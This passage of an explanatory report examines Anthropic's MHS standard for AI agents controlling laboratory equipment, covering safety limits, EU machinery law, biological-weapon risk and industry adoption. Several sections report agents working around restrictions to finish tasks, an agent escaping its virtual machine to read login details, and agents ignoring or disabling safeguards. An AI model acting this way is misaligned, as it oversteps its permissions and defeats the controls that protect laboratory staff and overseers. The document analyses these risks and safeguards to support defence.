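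Most of those mistakes might do little harm, but declared limits would not catch many of them. A robot that delivers 98 microlitres when it should deliver 100 stays well within any sensible limit. Laboratories need known samples, repeat measurements and regular calibration to find errors of that size.

### Going around the driver

An agent with command-line access to the laboratory's computer may be able to bypass the MHS driver, as an older scheduling program can. If the driver rejects a temperature, the agent could in principle write a few lines of code to send that temperature through the manufacturer's own interface.

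An agent might do this without meaning any harm, simply to finish its task. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction. TNW also notes that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could escape the virtual machine meant to contain it and read login details on a Mac.

Laboratories can make such workarounds much harder by running the driver on a separate computer and giving the agent no access to the manufacturer's interface. They can also set the limit inside the instrument.

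People can also attack the equipment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) warns that a compromised agent, account or driver could expose machines to unauthorised commands. A compromised driver is particularly serious in MHS because the driver contains the limits. An attacker could remove the protection by changing a maximum from 70 °C to 700 °C, without changing the agent. Manufacturers could digitally sign each driver so that laboratories can detect changes. Anthropic's announcement does not mention signed drivers or command logs. eSecurity Planet recommends treating the link between AI and machinery as critical control infrastructure rather than an ordinary software integration.

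### Software limits and certified safety functions

A certified safety function has to keep working when parts of the machine fail. An MHS driver could read a door sensor and keep a robotic arm from starting while the door is open. But if the driver freezes after the arm starts, opening the door may not stop the arm.

A conventional safety circuit instead connects two switches on the door to a relay that cuts power to the motor. Either switch can stop the arm, and the relay prevents a restart if their signals differ. The circuit works without the laboratory's computer, the network or the AI model.

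ISO 13849, a widely used standard for machine controls, grades safety functions partly by how often they may fail dangerously. The second-highest grade requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous use. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by observation alone would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a failure. Engineers instead analyse the design, using the known failure rates of its parts and checking that the circuit can detect its own faults.

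Neither Anthropic nor the partners that have described MHS's limits say that those limits meet such a standard. ScanImage's emergency stop sounds better designed than an ordinary command because it cannot get stuck in a queue, but MBF Bioscience does not describe it as certified. AWS's emergency stop for groups of robots works over a network, so it cannot replace a wired button beside each machine.

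Laboratories can use both kinds of protection. The safety circuit cuts the power when somebody opens the door, and the MHS driver reports to the agent why the arm has stopped. The agent can then pause the rest of the experiment, but only a person in the room should be able to restart the arm.

### How often an agent should ask for approval

Human approval can catch mistakes that declared limits miss, but it can leave an overnight experiment waiting until morning, as happened at QuEra.

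Whether an agent should wait for a person's approval depends on the cost of the delay and of a possible accident. Suppose an idle machine costs a laboratory $200 an hour and a mistake would cause $50,000 of damage. A seven-hour wait costs $1,400, so it is worthwhile if the action has more than a 2.8 percent chance of causing the damage and the person would reliably prevent it. During the day, when somebody can answer in ten minutes, the wait costs about $33 and the threshold falls to about 0.07 percent, so an agent could reasonably ask more often then. This calculation works only for damage to property, and an action that might injure somebody should have much stricter rules.

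Asking for approval too often can also reduce safety. A researcher who receives 200 requests in a day, nearly all harmless, may start approving them without reading them. Overly strict limits have a similar effect, because users who repeatedly lose good experiments to them are likely to raise the limits or turn them off.

Good limits can make an agent more independent as well as safer. If engineers have established that every combination of settings within certain bounds is harmless, the agent can try any of them without asking. QuEra's laser tuning worked this way, because the system could reverse a bad setting. The agent then needs approval only for actions that nobody can reverse, such as using up a rare sample. Such bounds are harder to find for biology, where many steps change the sample permanently.

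### Access to the preview

Laboratories and manufacturers have to apply to use MHS. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it chooses among applicants, what training they need or whether they must report accidents. Participants may have agreed to terms that Anthropic has not made public.

A small preview limits how many people a design flaw could hurt, and gives Anthropic a chance to fix it before manufacturers build it into thousands of machines. But Anthropic's early partners include experts in automation and robotics, who may notice mistakes that an ordinary laboratory would miss, so the preview may not show how safely ordinary laboratories would use the standard.

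The restriction does not stop people from connecting AI models to equipment in other ways, and the code they write may have no limits. If MHS's limits work well, keeping the standard private delays a safety improvement for these users.

Anthropic made several promises about safety when it opened the preview. Little had appeared by early December 2026.

| What Anthropic planned | Status in early December 2026 |
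|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, built with launch partners | No sign of publication |
| A physical safety roadmap | No sign of publication |
| Findings from the preview, as part of guidance on safe use | Due when the standard becomes open source |
| An open-source release | No date announced |

The December study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues comes closest to a published safety evaluation, but it did not test laboratory equipment connected through MHS. Researchers could evaluate MHS by testing agents with faulty reference files, loose sensors and harmful sequences of permitted commands, then reporting how often the limits prevented damage.

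The physical safety roadmap is mainly about deliberate misuse. Anthropic says the roadmap will strengthen the company's safeguards policy and the enforcement of that policy. These measures could restrict what people do with Claude, but MHS also works with other companies' models, which Anthropic does not control. Protection against accidents will therefore depend more on the limits themselves and the guidance for using them.

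Releasing the findings together with the standard is convenient for new users, but it leaves outsiders little time to respond. If Anthropic published the findings a few months earlier, engineers could suggest changes before manufacturers began to rely on the final design.

### When EU law might treat a limit as a safety component

The European Union's new rules on machinery apply from 20 January 2027. TNW argues that an MHS file limiting a robotic arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have created a regulated safety component. That may be so, depending on what the limit protects and how the file is supplied.

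The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that its maker intends to perform a safety function, meaning a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. The component qualifies only if it is placed on the market separately from the machine, its failure would endanger people, and the machine can work without it or with an ordinary part in its place.

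| Example of an MHS limit | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A temperature limit that protects only a protein sample | Not a safety component, because its failure does not endanger people |
| A speed limit that an arm's manufacturer includes to protect people nearby | Part of the machine, so the manufacturer must assess it with the arm |
| A separate driver that a company sells to keep people safe around another company's arm | Probably a safety component |
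| A limit that a laboratory writes for its own arm | Probably not a safety component, because the laboratory does not place it on the market |

The rules can still apply to a driver that a company gives away, because a free product can count as placed on the market if the company supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The plain-language notes in an MHS driver are less likely to qualify than a numerical limit, because a written instruction to move slowly resembles one in a manual, while a check that blocks fast movements is a protective measure.

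A laboratory that writes its own limits could still take on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities, because the regulation can assign them to anyone who substantially modifies a machine. A software change can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs new protection as a result. Giving an agent control of a robotic arm beside people might meet these conditions, unlike letting it read a thermometer. The regulation exempts machinery specially built for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory, which might cover a one-off test rig but would not cover a liquid handler sold to hundreds of customers.

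#### Which components need outside assessment

TNW adds that manufacturers of some high-risk products will no longer be able to certify their own compliance. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, independent assessment is compulsory for only six categories of machinery.

Two of the six concern safety functions that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. A fixed speed limit in an MHS driver would not fall into either, even if an AI model requested the movement, because the limit does not learn or change by itself. An AI system that uses a camera to stop the arm when somebody approaches is more likely to fall into one of them. It is less clear whether a model that no longer learns after its maker has trained it counts as self-evolving.

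Both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act can apply to such a system. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, meant partly to reduce the overlap between the two laws, came into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that both laws could cover. The Council of the EU says the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI embedded in products will not apply until 2 August 2028.

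#### The date of application

The amendments did not postpone the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the existing Machinery Directive, according to a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendments. Some older guides give 14 January, but IBF Solutions notes that the EU later corrected this date in the original text.

Machines placed on the EU market before 20 January can remain on sale under the old directive, so the new rules will not apply to most existing laboratory equipment unless it is substantially modified. Manufacturers of new machines may have to act before all the relevant technical standards are ready. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advised in May that they must still assess the risks, using current technical standards and taking account of the latest science. A manufacturer that wants to include MHS limits in a new arm would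 therefore need to assess them without waiting for Anthropic's findings from the preview.

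## Whether AI-run laboratories make biological weapons easier to produce

Declared limits protect people and equipment from an agent's mistakes, but they do little to stop a user who intends harm. A liquid handler that never exceeds its permitted volumes can be used to develop a weapon as well as a vaccine. Biological weapons are a particular concern because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team points out.

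MHS would add to the danger of biological weapons if it removed an obstacle that now stops people from making them. One long-standing view is that the main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, which automation is partly meant to replace.

### The wet-lab bottleneck

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle cells, liquids and chemicals. According to the wet-lab bottleneck argument, papers and textbooks already contain much of the relevant knowledge, but few people have the practical skill to use it. If so, advice from an AI model would add only limited danger, because most people would still fail at the lab work.

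The argument draws on research into tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi popularised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and the successful ones had contact with people who already had a working laser. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied similar reasoning to state weapons programmes, which often struggled despite generous funding because the necessary skills belonged to particular people and teams.

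*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes get past the barrier, but not how many others tried and failed. It also involved chemistry rather than biology, where living cells can die or become contaminated days into an experiment.

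Another objection is that AI models might teach the missing skill. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio warns in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that models increasingly help with laboratory troubleshooting, which used to require years of training. A beginner who can photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what went wrong can get advice about that experiment, as they would from a tutor. Researchers can only measure how much this helps by testing beginners in a real laboratory.

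### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models.

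Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks ranged from accurate pipetting and growing cells to producing a harmless virus. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no scientific protocols or technical help. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

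The researchers registered the main measure of success in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked requests cannot explain the results.

| Outcome | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
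| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row is the main result, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The only statistically significant difference in the table was among regular attenders. That comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the two groups may no longer have been as similar as random assignment made them.

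#### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hardly anyone completed the core tasks, so the trial could not precisely measure how AI assistance affected success rates. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI assistance cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between.

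Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

After the main results were known, the researchers planned an analysis that combined all five tasks. It estimated a probability of about 86 percent that AI assistance had some benefit. Its best estimate was that assistance made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

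The models were least useful for work that required exact biological details. They often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to hold and move things. Participants with AI also became less convinced over time that it was helping them.

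#### How far the results apply in late 2026

The trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. By December 2026 these models were more than a year old and much weaker than the current ones, so the results don't rule out a larger benefit today. Users may also have become better at asking for help since the trial, in which 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse.

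Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be outside it. The organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

The trial also tested people doing the work by hand. Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate what would happen if novices could combine AI models with tools that automate laboratory work. MHS is one such tool.

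### Could machines supply the missing skill?

Machines can already supply some of the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Liquid handlers, for example, are built to pipette accurately. In the trial, so many participants initially failed the pipetting task that the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to the next tasks.

MHS is also designed to capture tacit knowledge directly, through the tags in its drivers. Reusable skills, like those that recorded the lesson about bubbles at Genentech, could pass one expert's explanation to everyone who installs them. This would save honest laboratories a lot of frustration, but it would be just as helpful to people the expert would have refused to teach.

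Cheaper integration could also make weapons easier to produce, because connecting the equipment might otherwise require a specialist who could ask what it was for. Low-cost hardware is also gaining MHS support. Hugging Face is adding it to its robotics library, and Raspberry Pi, which makes small, inexpensive computers, is enabling it on several products.

A user may not need to own the equipment, because remote or "cloud" laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that AI agents and cloud laboratories together could further reduce the expertise needed for advanced biology.

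#### What automation does not yet replace

MHS lowers the cost of connecting instruments, but not of buying them. A low-cost arm that can move a plate does not replace an incubator or a sterile workspace. People also have to load, clean and repair the instruments. Misplaced labware caused most of Automata's robotic-arm errors, which suggests that an automated laboratory still depends heavily on careful people.

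Claude still needs what Anthropic calls "expert oversight". A novice in place of Genentech's researchers might have let it keep stirring the foaming sample. And if a model recommends the wrong materials, as models often did for the novices, an automated liquid handler will still dispense them accurately.

Obtaining materials is a separate barrier because suppliers can refuse an order. However, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team notes that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and widely available equipment have already weakened this barrier. Staff at a shared or remote laboratory may also notice a suspicious experiment, though they will see less of the work as more of it runs overnight without them.

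Partial automation may add little to the danger. Suppose an experiment has five steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each one, and so about a 3 percent chance of completing all five. A machine that made one step certain would raise the overall chance only to about 6 percent, but machines that raised the chance for every step to 90 percent would raise it to 59 percent. The danger could therefore grow slowly while automation covers only a few steps, then quickly once it covers nearly all of them.

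In the published MHS trials, trained scientists or engineers ran isolated tasks, so the trials do not show that a novice could use MHS to complete a long biological project. In late 2026, MHS probably adds little to the danger posed by a lone beginner. It may add more to the danger posed by a group that has a laboratory and some training but no automation engineers, because MHS would save the group the work it is least able to do.

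#### Which claims are about MHS

Three of these claims are about MHS itself: that it makes instruments easier to connect, that it records practical knowledge in a form agents can use, and that it is reaching low-cost hardware. The evidence for them comes mainly from Anthropic and its partners, and none of it is about weapons.

The claims about remote laboratories, cheaper DNA and better troubleshooting by AI models are about automation and biotechnology in general. They would still hold if Anthropic had never developed MHS.

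Nobody seems to have published a test of whether MHS helps novices with wet-lab work. Researchers could run one by repeating the 2025 trial with current models and adding a third group that uses equipment connected through MHS. They could use harmless materials, as the original trial did, and measure how often the third group needed an expert's help.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic judges the chemical and biological risk of its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and then use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background, so these people are fairly similar to the participants in the 2025 trial.

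CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic describes these weaknesses in its account of Mythos 5.1: the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic and technical judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would be likely to catch.

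Anthropic writes that it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has passed the CB-1 threshold, so as a precaution it treats its strongest models as if they have. Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe with its protections in place to be "low, but still not negligible".

Whether a model reaches the CB-2 threshold has also become harder to judge. When Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5, it decided that the model fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

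#### The decision on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to solve a difficult research problem with the model's help, on either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without Mythos 5.2.

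Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the model may have made the teams about seven times as fast. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. These figures are based on the graders' opinions, since no teams attempted the same work without AI.

The finished plans were less impressive, and no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. A model with these faults is a poor replacement for an expert, though it can save one a great deal of time.

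Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but is not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. An outside assessment of the previous model, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2 but considered the testing too shallow for more powerful models. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Practical laboratory work would be an obvious one to include.

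The tests Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 cover knowledge, planning and biological design. None of them has the model operate laboratory equipment, so they assess how much a model could help as an adviser or designer, not how much more it could help if it also ran the experiments.

### Why Claude's safeguards do not travel with MHS

Anthropic protects its strongest models partly with classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Much of the protection is therefore part of the service through which Anthropic offers the model.

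Anthropic can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes cases of biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos.

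These controls have gaps even on Anthropic's own service. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, lasted eleven months. Legitimate and harmful research can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says sophisticated users can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, which is partly why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

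An MHS driver has much less information than the AI model, because it receives commands without the conversation that led to them. A command to dispense 50 microlitres is the same in a hospital test and a weapons project. Anthropic also has no account to close if the user has chosen another company's model.

The user might also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people could modify such models to get around their safeguards. Once MHS is open source, the same people could connect a modified model to their equipment without asking Anthropic. A licence could forbid using MHS for weapons, but it is unlikely to deter someone prepared to build one.

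Building checks into the driver would give only limited protection. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments by the research organisation RAND suggesting that safeguards inside individual biological software tools are not enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. A driver on a computer that the user controls would have the same weakness.

Anyone who used Claude through an open MHS would still face Claude's classifiers and account checks. SiLA 2 and PyLabRobot are already public, and a capable programmer can use either to connect a model without such safeguards to laboratory equipment. The added danger of an open MHS is that it could make this quicker and easier for people with less skill.

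### Checkpoints that work with any model

Other safeguards do not depend on which model the user chooses, because they control access to equipment or materials.

| Checkpoint | What it can control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules for MHS | Who receives the software during the preview | Ends when the standard becomes open source |
| Equipment logs | Records of what each device did | An owner can switch off or delete its own logs |
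| Customer screening by remote laboratories | Who can run experiments, and which ones | Does not cover privately owned laboratories |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Who can order DNA, and which sequences | Works only if suppliers screen and keep their methods current |

During the research preview, Anthropic can refuse applicants. Afterwards, equipment makers and laboratories could still decide who may operate each machine, for example by requiring users to log in. This would help a university keep outsiders from using its equipment, but it would not stop a malicious owner from misusing their own.

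Logs have a similar limitation, because a list of volumes and temperatures reveals little about the purpose of the work. In a shared laboratory, a record kept on a separate computer could show that somebody had run an unapproved experiment overnight, but it would be more useful if it linked the commands to the user and the materials. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point about monitoring agents, where warning signs may be spread across many actions and not appear in any single request.

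#### Screening by remote laboratories

Unlike a driver, a remote laboratory can verify the customer's identity and institution, ask about the purpose of the work, and review the whole experiment before staff or robots begin. The Frontier Model Forum suggests access restrictions, extra authorisation, logging and human review for higher-risk biological work, and a remote laboratory could apply all four.

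Automatic checks alone would produce many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 orders, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones. Staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders, and the software might still miss the malicious one. Verifying each customer first would reduce the number of strangers whose orders need close attention, leaving trained reviewers more time for unusual work.

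Screening matters more as AI agents place more of the orders, because laboratory staff may never speak to the person responsible. A laboratory could require a named human customer to take responsibility for every order.

#### Screening DNA orders

DNA-synthesis companies make genetic material to order. Many compare requested sequences with lists of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. These checks can stop a project even if it uses a private laboratory and an AI model without safeguards, as long as it needs to order synthetic DNA from an outside supplier.

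AI makes this screening harder because it can help people redesign biological sequences. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent tests found that upgraded screening tools could detect some dangerous sequences that AI had altered or that had been divided into fragments. The tools may still miss other dangerous sequences, so suppliers have to keep updating their methods. Anthropic also tests whether its models could help someone get past the screening.

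DNA screening is probably the most useful of the four checkpoints against someone who owns the necessary equipment, because the other three depend largely on that person's cooperation or on someone else owning the machines. Screening is less useful if customers can switch to a supplier that does not screen. In June 2026, an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

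## Adoption and rival approaches, August to December 2026

The effect of MHS on useful research or misuse depends on how many machines support it. Anthropic named ten equipment and software companies that were working with MHS or considering it in August 2026. By early December, none of them seems to have announced a finished product that supports it.

### What the companies had committed to

The table lists the companies from the weakest commitment to the strongest, based on Anthropic's descriptions at the launch.

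| Company | Stage in August 2026 | Equipment or software |
|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Exploring | Smart instruments and autonomous laboratories |
| QIAGEN | Testing | QIAsymphony Connect, which purifies DNA and RNA |
| Doosan Robotics | Testing | Robotic arms, for quality checks and work shared between robots |
| Universal Robots | Planning support | Its robotics platform |
| Tecan | Adding support | Fluent liquid handlers |
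| Automata | Adding support | LINQ laboratory-automation platform |
| MBF Bioscience | Adding support | ScanImage microscope software |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Adding support | Strands Robots library |
| Hugging Face | Adding support | LeRobot robotics library |
| Raspberry Pi | Adding support | Several products, after successful tests with a camera |

Even the companies adding support had released little. MBF Bioscience was still testing its driver, and Strands Agents offered the AWS version only to participants in the research preview.

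Some of Danaher's instruments might become available through MHS before Danaher commits to the standard. In February, its subsidiary Beckman Coulter Life Sciences agreed to integrate its liquid handlers and genomic and cell-analysis equipment with Automata's LINQ platform, according to SelectScience's *Beckman Coulter Life Sciences partners with Automata to accelerate AI-ready laboratory automation* (2026). Automata is adding MHS to LINQ, so an agent might be able to access those instruments through the platform.

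QIAGEN has a reason to move slowly. 1stOncology's *QIAGEN Launches QIAsymphony Connect for Automated Clinical Nucleic Acid Extraction* (2026) reports that the company began selling QIAsymphony Connect on 27 August, the day Anthropic announced MHS. QIAGEN's *QIAsymphony Connect User Manual* (2026) labels the machine for in vitro diagnostic use, meaning tests on patient samples. If an agent could change the settings, QIAGEN and its customers would probably have to show that test results remained reliable. An agent that only advises the operator, as in QIAGEN's proof of concept, should need less checking.

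QIAGEN, Tecan and Doosan Robotics do not seem to have published anything of their own about MHS, though Tecan and Doosan have announced AI projects with the chipmaker NVIDIA. In June, Tecan used an NVIDIA toolkit to add agents to Introspect, its software for analysing how laboratories run (Tecan, 2026). analytica-world's *Tecan aims to bring unused lab data to life with NVIDIA* says the collaboration also covers AI models for Tecan's future instruments. Doosan is developing what it calls an Agentic Robot OS, which NVIDIA says will help the company move from making robot arms to supplying complete AI-based systems.

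These projects could coexist with MHS. A laboratory could learn from Introspect that its liquid handler stands idle every afternoon, then have an agent using MHS give the machine more work. But both companies have other AI projects for their engineers to work on and would lose little if MHS failed.

Hugging Face may soon be in a similar position. Forlini reported in August that NVIDIA was set to buy it for $13 billion. Hugging Face's first robot of its own, a duck unveiled the day MHS launched, does not use the standard. LeRobot is open source, so other developers could maintain its MHS support if a new owner lost interest.

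### Four robot arms at Universal Robots

Universal Robots has gone further than the "plans" Anthropic attributed to it in August. Its *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* describes a demonstration with four cobots, robotic arms designed to work near people. Each arm had its own application. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found the arms on the network, set them up and had them pass objects to one another as a single system. It worked from plain-language instructions, and the engineers could ask it to improve the process while they watched.

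The agent controlled the arms through PolyScope X, the company's control system, which accepts commands from other software. The company's existing safety system kept final control. Limits declared in MHS can stop the agent earlier, so the safety system has to act less often. This arrangement is sensible because an error in an MHS driver does not disable the safety system.

Universal Robots calls the result the strongest evidence it has seen that an agent could eventually do a real part of integration work. However, it doesn't report how long the setup took, how many times it ran the demonstration or how often the arms failed. All four arms also came from one manufacturer, whereas MHS is mainly meant to connect machines from different manufacturers. The company says the hard part of automation is everything around the robot, including connections to other machines and to the industrial computers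 that control them. A better test would add a conveyor from another company and an older machine with poor documentation.

The company has not tried MHS on mobile robots, though it expects the approach to work on them. It hopes small manufacturers will eventually be able to give a group of robots a new job by describing it. That would help factories that make many products in small numbers, where reprogramming can cost more than a short production run is worth.

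### Whether Anthropic had opened MHS

Anthropic had apparently not made MHS open source by early December, though the latest dated evidence is its announcement as it stood on 20 November. On 1 September, TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals its view of how AI agents should interact* called the project experimental and the open release "eventual".

There is also no public sign that Anthropic revised the specification or stopped taking applications. Universal Robots calls the specification "provisional", so participants should expect changes, and some may already have received them privately. Anthropic has not said how many laboratories applied or were accepted, so it may also have admitted more without announcing it.

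### What would make MHS spread

Manufacturers gain little from supporting a standard that few customers use, and customers gain little from one that few machines support. Anthropic has tried to address this by recruiting both groups before the open release. Users can also write drivers for machines they already own, as the Carnegie Mellon team did, so MHS can be useful before manufacturers adopt it.

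#### Manufacturers' incentives

Supporting MHS can help a manufacturer sell instruments to laboratories that want to use agents. But customers who no longer depend on the manufacturer's software can also more easily buy their next machine elsewhere. A small company trying to enter the market therefore has more to gain than a large one that sells complete systems.

Universal Robots has a clear reason to take part, since it sells arms that other companies build into larger systems and may sell more of them if integration becomes cheaper. Companies that earn much of their income from integration or their own scheduling software could lose some of that business. Large customers can give these companies a reason to take part by refusing to buy closed equipment, as the signatories of the July letter of intent say they will.

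#### Old instruments

Kemeny told Forlini that scientists would eventually buy instruments that worked with MHS "out of the box". Even if every new instrument already did, laboratories would take years to replace their existing ones. One that replaces a tenth of its instruments each year would have MHS built into only 30 percent of them after three years.

Anthropic is also helping manufacturers add MHS to existing products, which would be much faster wherever a software update is enough. Instruments without a programmable interface are harder because the manufacturer would have to add one, and it has little reason to spend money on instruments it no longer sells. A laboratory may still be able to automate an instrument's on-screen controls, but an instrument with only knobs and switches would need new hardware or a robot to operate them.

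#### Tests of conformity

To require MHS in a purchase contract, a buyer needs a way to check whether a machine complies. Without an agreed test, a manufacturer could advertise MHS support for a driver that reads the temperature but cannot change it. The buyer might discover this only after delivery, and the contract would not make clear who was at fault.

Public tests would also help manufacturers, who could run them after every software update. The tests should cover failures as well as normal commands. For example, a tester could request a temperature above the maximum, unplug a sensor and press the emergency stop during a movement, then check that every driver reports these events the same way.

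#### Neutral governance

Manufacturers may hesitate to build a standard into equipment that will last ten years if one AI company can change it at any time. Competing AI companies may also worry that Anthropic will design MHS to suit Claude. An independent organisation could reduce both concerns by publishing changes in advance and giving other companies a say in them.

Anthropic has done this before with MCP, which it donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol* says the donation was meant to keep MCP neutral. ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'* reports that the payments company Block and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI also made founding contributions.

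Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation about 13 months after releasing it as open source. If MHS became open source in early 2027 and followed the same schedule, it would reach a foundation in early 2028. Anthropic has not promised to donate MHS, and a hardware standard may need a different organisation, with more instrument makers and safety engineers among its members.

### Laboratories run with other companies' models

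AI companies can also work directly with a laboratory that is already automated. OpenAI did this with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose automated laboratory ran experiments that GPT-5 had designed. This way, the AI company has to connect to only one laboratory, whose engineers have already connected the instruments.

This avoids the slow work of persuading many manufacturers to adopt a standard. It suits experiments that a customer can send away, but not those that use a microscope a neuroscientist has built around a living animal. The connection also helps other laboratories only if they use the same software.

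MHS competes with a laboratory's own control software rather than with OpenAI's models, since it works with any company's model. A company like Ginkgo would have little reason to replace software that already works, but it might use MHS to add new instruments.

### Models trained to control robots

Robot-specific models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, learn to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says developers usually train a model on recordings of a person remotely controlling a robot through hundreds of repetitions of a task. He had expected some tasks, such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of touch, but the robotics company Physical Intelligence managed them with cameras alone by using more demonstrations.

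A laboratory would need such a robot to be very reliable. If it handled 96 percent of objects correctly, a procedure with ten independent handling steps would finish without a failure only about 66 percent of the time, so the robot would also have to notice and correct its mistakes.

MHS and a robot-specific model could do different parts of the same job. An agent could use MHS to start the liquid handler and check the plate reader, then direct the robot to carry a plate between them. The robot's own model would work out how to grip the plate. This division would avoid the delay of having a language model choose every movement.

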